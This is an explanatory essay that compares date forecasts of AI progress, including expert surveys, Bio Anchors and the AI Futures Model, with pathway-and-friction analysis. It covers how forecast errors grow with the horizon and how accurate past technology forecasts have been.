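# Preparing for a Technology of Unknown Timing: Pathway-and-Friction Analysis Compared with Date Forecasts

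## What the two methods tell a decision-maker

Technology forecasters estimate whether, when and how a technical change will happen so that governments, firms and other organisations can prepare. They mostly use one of two methods. Some predict a date, either as a single year or as a spread of probabilities over many years. Others use pathway-and-friction analysis, in which they list the causal routes by which the change could arrive, judge what might slow or stop progress on each, and then monitor both the routes and the obstacles. The two methods draw on different evidence and go wrong for different reasons, and planners can do different things with the results.

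Artificial intelligence supplies a question that people have approached by both methods: when will AI match human experts?

### One question, three answers

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions like this to a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled generalist forecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's answer was 2050, which is a point prediction, a forecast that names one date or value.

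A forecast of a single year is easy to use. Suppose a ministry needs ten years to rebuild its professional training system. This is its lead time, the time needed to decide on a preparation and complete it. If the forecast year is 2050, the ministry starts work in 2040.

The panel also gave a date distribution, which attaches a probability to each possible arrival date. The experts put 25 percent on 2039 or earlier and 75 percent on 2065 or earlier. All these figures assume that the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Multiplying by that 80 percent gives overall probabilities of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These results are rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. The ministry that starts in 2040 therefore runs about a one-in-five risk that the change arrives before its work begins.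 On these numbers, the year by which the experts think the event more likely than not falls somewhat after 2050.

A ministry that has the full distribution can decide how large a risk of being late it will accept. Let F(t) be the probability that the change has happened by year t, L the lead time, and a the accepted risk. The latest acceptable start is the year s for which F(s + L) = a. If a is 20 percent and L is ten years, s is 2029. A ministry that sees only the median and plans backwards from it accepts a risk of about 40 percent without having discussed it.

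Neither the year nor the distribution includes the reasoning behind it. If chip supplies collapse in 2028, or AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, the ministry will want to know whether to move its start date. It cannot work that out from the percentiles, so it has to wait for the next survey or guess.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a third kind of answer by mapping how AI could go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. It describes four pathways, or causal routes by which a change could come about: larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, organised groups of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. It also lists seven frictions, which are things that slow progress along a pathway. A friction that stops progress for years or for good is a blocker. It also recommends that forecasters track indicators, which are observable quantities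 or events that are more likely on some pathways than on others.

A map like this gives the ministry something to watch, though no start date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planners who rely on long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and human researchers checked it. The ministry could write either event into its plan as a trigger, an indicator value at which it has agreed in advance to act. Whether that is wise depends on the warning time, which is the time between recognising a signal and the change that follows. A ministry with a lead time of ten years gains little from a signal that comes two years before the change.

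The map also has an obvious weakness. It lists pathways without indicating how soon any of them might deliver, which makes it a poor argument for spending the ministry's limited money on retraining this year rather than on hospitals.

### What counts as arrival

"Matching human experts" can mean several things, and the forecast date depends heavily on which is meant. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all domains, and illustrate it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A system that reached expert level in every domain, but no higher, would lie between the two. The panel's test, which it also labels AGI, falls in this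 middle range and is much stricter than the median-human definition.

The dates that surveys produce can depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly polls researchers who publish at the main AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the results from December 2024. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not reach 50 percent for all occupations being automatable until 2098. The survey team does not know why the gap is so wide, but thinks definitions and framing account for part of it.

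The comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is odd too. Doing "every task" looks harder than doing 90 percent of non-physical professional tasks, yet its median date is eight years earlier. The two medians don't contradict each other, because different people answered at different times and under different conditions. But a planner who treated them as measuring the same thing would conclude that AI will be able to do every task before it can do most office work.

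Sarma and colleagues think that confusion over words explains only some of this disagreement. When definitions are held constant, people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. This is a fair example of deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or probabilities. An insurer with a century of stable flood records faces risk, but not deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, planners often stop looking for the plan that is best on one forecast. In robust decision making, for instance, they look for plans that perform tolerably across many futures. An adaptive plan sets early actions, later options and the triggers for switching between them.

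### Two contrasts that people run together

Complaints about AI timelines often mix two objections. One is that a single year hides the forecaster's uncertainty. Giving a distribution fixes this and requires no theory of how AI improves. The panel, for example, gave 2039 and 2065 alongside 2050 without committing to any account of the causes.

The other objection is that date forecasts leave out mechanisms, and adding percentiles doesn't address this. A planner can know the panel's whole distribution without knowing which events should shift it.

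These contrasts are independent of each other. A forecaster who reasons from mechanisms can produce either a single number or a distribution. Genewein and colleagues produce a single number when they calculate that available computing power, suitably adjusted, would grow a thousandfold by about the end of the decade if present trends hold. Another forecaster might produce a distribution by running many versions of a growth model and counting how often they cross some threshold by a given year. An argument against medians is therefore not enough to justify listing pathways, because someone persuaded that medians mislead could ask for better distributions instead.

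Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of answer by making a probability conditional on an event. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether, in the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 percent, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, gave 8 percent. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent. Unlike the first two figures, this one is tied to a development that a planner can watch for. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, including ones conditional on policy. A 20 percent probability is of limited help to an official who needs to know whether a given action would change it.

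### *From AGI to ASI* as an example of the second method

Genewein and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, published their report in June 2026 and have since revised it. They set out to map AI progress beyond AGI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". The pathways they describe can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up another. For each friction, they list forces that might counter it, and they treat how much it will eventually matter as an open research question.

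According to the pathway-and-friction analysis, progress would stop exactly at human level only if several frictions proved to be blockers at once. The analysis concludes, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to stall before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly through it to a weak form of ASI. Even if the most advanced systems stopped improving, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. If computing costs fell fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This estimate could be wrong, for instance if useful work comes to require ever larger models. Still, it gives planners a reason to prepare for cheap automated cognitive work even if they don't know when AGI will arrive.

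They distrust medians because differences in assumed yearly growth compound into plausible outcomes so far apart that the median may resemble very few of them. They estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency, by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, giving a factor of ten billion over ten years. But they also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency, which would double the yearly factor and multiply the ten-year total by 2 to the power of 10, or about a thousand. Even rounding 11.25 down to 10 removes more than two thirds of the ten-year total.

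Dates become even harder to forecast if AI speeds up AI research, because the growth rate may itself rise as the systems improve. One such pattern, hyperbolic growth, reaches infinity at a finite date on paper. Real processes run into limits first and flatten out, but nobody knows where the flattening would begin. Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out, which would set one exponential process against another. The long-run result depends on the difference between their rates. If acceleration adds 40 percentage points a year and rising difficulty subtracts 35, the net rate is five points, and an error of five points in either figure could double it or reduce it to zero. Early data will not be enough to tell which.

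The argument is sound, but it applies more strongly to forecasts of the level reached by a given date than to forecasts of the date at which steady exponential growth reaches a given level. At tenfold growth a year, a ten-billionfold increase takes ten years. At 22.5-fold growth, it takes about seven and a half. The two rates give levels that differ by more than a thousandfold after ten years, but the dates at which they reach the ten-billionfold increase differ by less than three years. For someone trying to date AGI, the worse difficulty is that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires. At tenfold growth, each factor of ten in that requirement shifts the date by a year. Genewein and colleagues themselves regard the translation of compute into ability as a harder problem than the growth of compute.

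Proponents of pathway-and-friction analysis also see a role for quantitative forecasting. They ask for models that link effective compute to AI abilities and to the economy, weighted ensembles of such models, and thresholds that would separate one scenario from another. Only the scaling pathway currently has a historical record that anyone can fit a model to, so the numbers they ask for do not yet exist for the other pathways.

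They call their map "likely incomplete". They also assume that researchers will have sufficiently solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption, and they point out that poor alignment might itself slow progress, because developers could make little use of unsafe systems for automated research. A planner chiefly worried about loss of control will have to supply much of the analysis of alignment themselves.

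They also give a date range, writing that the possibility of passing AGI and reaching ASI "within the next decade or two" cannot easily be dismissed. They attach no probability to this range, so it is neither a point prediction nor a distribution, and it is hard to see what could show it to be wrong. The source may also give readers pause, because Google DeepMind is one of the firms trying to build AGI, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is a reason to seek other people's lists too, but not an objection to any particular pathway or friction, since outsiders can examine each one for themselves.

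### Older roots

Pathway-and-friction analysis draws on ideas that are decades old. Motorola published an account of its technology roadmaps in 1987. In roadmapping, a group agrees on what a product must do, lists the technologies that might do it and estimates when each will mature. The group usually intends to build the product, so its estimates also serve as targets. In scenario planning, analysts write several coherent futures and test a strategy against each, without committing to bring any of them about. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in business in the 1970s. Assumption-based planning, which RAND analysts devised for the US Army around 1990, starts with an existing plan. Analysts list the assumptions on which the plan depends, identify those that events could overturn within the planning period, and choose "signposts" that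 would show an assumption starting to fail. They then look for actions that would make the assumption more likely to hold, and for others that would limit the damage if it failed. The indicators in pathway-and-friction analysis are similar, but besides warning of trouble for a plan, they may show that a technology is coming sooner than anyone had planned for.

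## How date forecasts are built and why their errors grow

Forecasters arrive at a date in three main ways. They ask experts, extend a measured trend until it crosses a threshold, or model what causes progress and run the model forward. These methods overlap, because causal models of AI take some inputs from trends and others from human judgement.

### Asking experts

AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. Its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew 2,778 respondents. Half of them gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The headline year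 is when the average curve passes 50 percent. This can differ from the median respondent's answer, which is the figure the Forecasting Research Institute reports for its panel.

The two ways of asking gave very different forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", the team's name for machines that can do every task. Respondents who named years gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted both equally and arrived at 2047. The first format alone would have given 2040, and the second 2057.

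Changing the event's description shifted the forecast more. The team also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The even-odds year for this was 2116, 69 years later. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, with occupations first if anything. Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because the team assigned the questions to random subsets of one pool.

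Every round has produced a gap of this kind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, put full automation 122 years away. The gap is smallest in the latest round, which AI Impacts reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026).

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
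| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 (latest) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a specific job such as a surgeon's may make full automation look harder. Some people may also have read "automation" as firms adopting the machines, although the wording asked only about feasibility. Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these explanations contributes. The result may also be partly an artefact of the method, since 2116 lies far beyond the 50 years that the fixed-period format usually covered. For many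 respondents in the half of the sample given that format, the shape of the curve fitted to their answers probably determined the year in which the probability reached 50%.

The long-range dates have also moved much more than the short-range ones. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved one year earlier on average. Planners therefore have more reason to trust a survey's answers about specific tasks than its date for human-level AI.

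Survey results also depend on who answers. For the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10 percent. According to Portfolio, the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its sample. Sarma and colleagues worry that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance about the people who ignored the invitation, but it doesn't address the researchers who were never invited.

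### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation uses a series of measurements instead of opinion. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI systems' output on text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. They extended the recent trend and estimated that by 2030 the leading models will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success, at minimally sufficient quality. This estimate depends on the trend continuing, so a planner needs to know how far such trends usually depart from their projections.

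Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They modeled the natural logarithm of cost, which follows a straight line when cost falls by a constant percentage each year, as a random walk with drift. Each year's log cost equals the previous year's plus a fixed trend and a random shock with variance s². Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels, the next year's price starts from the higher level. Forecasters who fit a straight line through the data assume instead that the price will return to the line.

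To make a forecast, the analyst averages the last m yearly changes in log cost and projects that average h years ahead from the latest value. This creates two errors. New shocks will arrive in each of the h years, and because they are independent their variances add up to s²h. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance s²/m, and projecting it over h years multiplies the error by h and the variance by h². Adding the two parts gives

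error variance = s²(h + h²/m).

With a ten-year record (m = 10), the variance one year ahead is s²(1 + 0.1), so the standard error is 1.05s. Ten years ahead, the variance is s²(10 + 10) and the standard error is 4.5s. At twenty years, the standard error is 7.7s. The two sources of error contribute equally when the horizon equals the length of the record, and the misjudged trend contributes more beyond that point. A longer record cannot bring the ten-year standard error below 3.2s, the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly.

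For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate s at 0.15, so yearly surprises of about 15 percent are ordinary. With ten years of data, a ten-year price forecast would then have a standard error of about a factor of two in either direction.

This simple version understates forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond tested it by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available by then and comparing them with what followed. In more than 6,000 such forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually slow progress makes another more likely. To match the observed errors, they set a correlation parameter to 0.63. With that value and m = 10, the one-year standard error hardly changes, while the ten-year figure rises from 4.5s to about 5.9s.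 The correction is uncertain, since estimating the parameter directly from the individual cost series gives only 0.25. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating s from a short record widens the range further.

They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over the period. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, but a forecaster partway through those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. The formula therefore probably understates the risk for a technology whose improvement is still in doubt.

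Analysts sometimes check an extrapolation against a different one. The best-known alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls with cumulative production rather than with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors have the same sign and a similar size, so both can easily be wrong even when they agree.

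### From an error in level to an error in date

To date an event from a cost trend, the forecaster picks a cost threshold and finds when the trend crosses it. The error in years is roughly the error in log cost at the crossing divided by the yearly fall in log cost. If log cost falls by 0.10 a year, as it did for solar panels, a forecast that is 0.10 too high at the crossing puts the date about a year late.

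Converting cost errors into date errors changes which technologies look predictable. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on the log scale, with noise of 0.24, so their cost levels are noisier than those of solar panels. But a typical yearly shock equals about half a year of trend for transistors and a year and a half for solar panels. By the simple formula with m = 10 and h = 10, the standard error of the date is about two years for transistors and nearly seven for solar panels.

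Errors in the date are also lopsided. At a trend of 0.10 a year, the cost of solar panels would halve in 6.9 years. Farmer and Lafond fitted their trend on 33 yearly changes, so its standard error is about 0.026 on the simple model. If the true trend is one standard error faster, the halving comes 1.4 years sooner. If it is one standard error slower, the halving comes 2.4 years later. A trend near zero would delay it indefinitely. This is one reason date distributions have long late tails, and why a plan that allows the same margin before and after the median date gets at least one of those margins wrong.

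Extrapolation works best when the threshold is obvious, such as the price of a competing product. For AGI, the threshold is the amount of effective compute required, which is unknown.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, usually called Bio Anchors, took that threshold from biology. It was the most influential AI timeline forecast of the early 2020s. The model needs the effective compute available now, C, the amount that AGI would require, R, and the factor g by which the available amount grows each year. If g is constant, the wait in years is

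log(R/C) / log(g).

Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses at R, one of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain. For growth, she projected how much companies would spend, how fast the price of computing would fall and how quickly better algorithms would get more out of each unit of computing. This produced a distribution of dates for AGI centred on the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits these inputs. It relies on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared a later version of the model, built by Tom Davidson in 2023, with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was on algorithmic efficiency, which they had improving by about 30 percent a year, while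 Epoch's figure is about 200 percent. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243.

Cotra based the 30 percent on thin evidence and a judgement. Her main source had measured how much computing later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing about 68 percent a year. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. On a logarithmic scale, her source showed about half the growth that Epoch later measured, and her adjustment halved it again. Astral Codex Ten attributes the low estimate to the choice of task. Measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones at the frontier. Cotra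 had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one.

A crude calculation shows how much this mattered. It assumes that physical computing grows 3.6-fold a year, which is Epoch's figure, and that all the rates stay constant. Effective compute then grows about 4.7-fold a year if algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, and nearly 11-fold if they improve by 200 percent. At the faster rate, any given gap closes in about two thirds of the time, so a wait of 33 years, from 2020 to 2053, shrinks to about 21 years and ends in the early 2040s. Davidson instead reached a similar date by adding the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022.

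The model was right about the importance of computing. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more of it, and effective compute has proved a workable measure of that progress. The evidence on R is much weaker. According to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but this is an impression, and no one has tested the anchors by measurement.

The judgment that the 2050s forecast was about twenty years too late is also provisional. The error in the algorithmic input is documented, but the error in the date is inferred from newer forecasts, since nobody has yet observed AGI arriving. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave a median of 2050 for their own, demanding definition of AGI.

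### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, a newer causal model, ties the threshold to what AI systems can do. Its nearest milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original version used time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. The modellers judged what time horizon an automated coder would need, translated it into effective compute, and simulated when that much compute would be available, which gave a probability distribution over dates.

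In April 2026, three months after releasing the model, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They had switched to a new version of METR's data and added recently tested models. They had also lowered their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

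Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. It had to manage, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. This threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings in task length. At 4 to 5.5 months per doubling, that brings the date forward by six to nine months, or between a third and a half of his total shift of about eighteen months. If the doublings get faster over time, as the modellers think they may, the cut contributes less. Lifland's median moved about as far without such a cut, so the new data and the shorter doubling time could have produced most of a shift this size on their own.

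The change in the requirement still matters because nobody has measured the time horizon an automated coder needs. A modeller can revise that number based on a few weeks with a new product, and the forecast date changes with it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

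They therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. A simplified version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the time it takes the excess over 1 to double at five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

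With so few inputs, it is easy to see which ones matter. Replacing the required uplift of 20 with 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. Present uplift matters far more, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found speedups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, but they may well overrate their own product. With the other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and one of 1.04 gives spring 2030. A better measurement of how much AI helps programmers today would therefore narrow the range of dates more than further argument about the definition of an automated coder.

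The three methods produce similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues take as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts are robust. The agreement is weak evidence because the methods are likely to share errors, as the two ways of extrapolating costs do. The same people chose the inputs, and all three methods feed the same underlying model.

Their overall forecasts from August also show how much the model leaves to judgement. Kokotajlo's median is now November 2027, with a 90 percent chance by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median is January 2029, and he does not reach 90 percent until January 2050. Lifland's median is January 2030, and he does not reach 90 percent until October 2070. The three share a model and much of their evidence, but their medians differ by up to about two years and their 90 percent dates by up to forty. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as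 is technically feasible, so a planner who expects regulation, or a pause by the companies, has to add the delay separately.

### Why name a date at all

Despite these weaknesses, one reason to keep date forecasts is that they can be scored. A forecast that gives a 90 percent chance by April 2030 can be checked against what happens, while a prediction that AI will be "transformative in the coming decades" is too vague to check. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and for long-range forecasts it comes late. But a model's inputs can be checked much sooner, as Crox did for a forecast for the 2050s within five years of the forecast being made. Forecasters can also be scored on nearer events. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* scores responses to a survey about 2025 and finds that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those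 who expected it later. Such scores can help identify poor forecasters, but they haven't yet settled the argument over long timelines.

Dates also make disagreement measurable. Because AI Impacts asked for years and probabilities, it could see that answers differed depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if respondents had said only that full automation was "a long way off".

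People who set budgets need them too, and Farmer and Lafond show how a distribution can guide spending. They imagine a technology that costs a third as much as solar panels did in 2013 and whose cost stays flat on average. If solar costs fall by 0.10 a year on the log scale, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about eleven years. An investor can also calculate the probability for any other year and compare it with the life of a power plant. Farmer and Lafond warn that a point forecast with large uncertainty can be dangerous if people take it too seriously, and they ask for error bars at the very least.

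Finally, a forecaster who produces a date must put a number on every step, including the ones they know least about. Cotra did not know how fast algorithms would improve, but she wrote down a rate, published her reasons and said that many readers would want to change it. Five years later, Crox could compare that rate with the data and find the error. Kokotajlo's three-year requirement could be checked in the same way, and when he changed it, readers could work out roughly how many months of the shift in his date came from the trend and how many from the new requirement.

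## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Unlike Cotra's model, which Crox scrutinised, most long-range technology forecasts are never checked, and many are too vague to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The forecasters did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be, so nobody can judge whether they were right. Forecasters also often leave out how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but badly if they gave each one a 90 percent chance. Few forecasting exercises include a simple forecast for comparison, such as an extension of the existing trend, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

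### Marking old predictions

Researchers have scored some collections of old forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn, the originator of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications passed. Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but people who call something very likely usually mean much more than an even chance, so the forecasts as a whole were overconfident about how much would arrive by then. The panel's scores do not separate innovations that came late from those that will never come, because both had failed by 2000.

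Forecasters of military technology seem to have done better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews predictions about 2020 that several authors made in the 1990s and calls their accuracy "respectably high". Open Philanthropy says this review and Albright's both have many of the problems described above, so their results may differ as much because of how the forecasts were scored as because of how accurate the forecasters were.

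*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of past forecasts affected their accuracy, and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts beat long-range ones, and quantitative methods beat qualitative ones. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were more accurate overall. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. However, the experts may have chosen safer events to predict.

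Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers, limited to long-range forecasts, but advised against drawing strong conclusions from it. The graders had treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for instance, forecasters described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the graders recorded an error of 13 years, even though the description was also accurate for 1985. They also recorded an error of zero for some forecasts that did not say when anything would happen. The follow-up took the 2013 review as its model, so similar grading decisions may partly explain that review's even split between early and late dates.

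### Energy costs

Cost forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of inventions because a price is a number. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts with statistical models on six energy technologies. The experts had given probability ranges for future costs in structured interviews and surveys, a method called expert elicitation. The models extended past cost trends, either over time or by Wright's law. Meng and colleagues checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts began.

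The models did better than the experts. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research centres involved, adds that their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. The comparison slightly favoured the models, because the experts made their forecasts in advance, while the researchers generated the model forecasts afterwards from data up to various past years. The researchers could therefore choose models with some idea of which kinds had worked. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding from six technologies that models usually outperform experts.

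Both methods were too pessimistic about progress. Median forecasts of 2019 costs were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that policies, together with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector in a way that the experts had not anticipated and the historical data did not reflect. If so, the errors had a common cause, and the five misses are much weaker evidence of a general bias than five independent ones would be. A common cause would also explain why these errors were mostly in one direction, while those in the broader collection studied by Fye and colleagues were not.

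Wind experts surveyed in 2015 made the same error, underestimating how far costs would fall over the next five years. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the new answers implied costs in 2050 about 50 percent lower than the first survey had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Extrapolating the long-term trend would have underestimated the decline too. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* puts the recent fall in onshore costs at 35 to 46 percent for each doubling of installed capacity, two to four times the long-term rate.

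Battery prices show how far such errors can shift a date. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* discusses a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. The best-fitting curve has battery packs reaching around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. A planner using the curve to predict when electric trucks would become competitive would have picked a date 26 years too late.

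These experts were also too sure of themselves. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of expert technology forecasts find actual values fall outside the stated ranges too often. For a planner, this is a separate problem from bias, because a forecast's central estimate can be wrong while its range is still wide enough to include the actual value.

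### Twenty-five years of world politics

Ten years is short for someone planning around AGI. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored experts' predictions since the 1980s, has one of the few datasets of numerical probabilities with a much longer horizon. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also judged whether various borders would change.

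Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. They compared people with a rule that always gave the actual frequency of such events over the period. This rule is hard to beat because nobody in 1997 could have known that frequency.

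| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

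Forecasts were less accurate further into the future, but at 25 years the nuclear specialists still gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not. Specialists were no more accurate than non-specialists on border changes. At 25 years, forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation by about six percentage points on average and underestimated border change by about three.

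The nuclear result depends on just three countries changing status, India, Pakistan and North Korea, so anyone who had worried about those three would have scored well. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and that participants judged about one country a minute. AGI is also a different sort of event, with no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Still, the study counts against the claim, common in arguments about AI timelines, that all forecasts beyond a decade or so are worthless.

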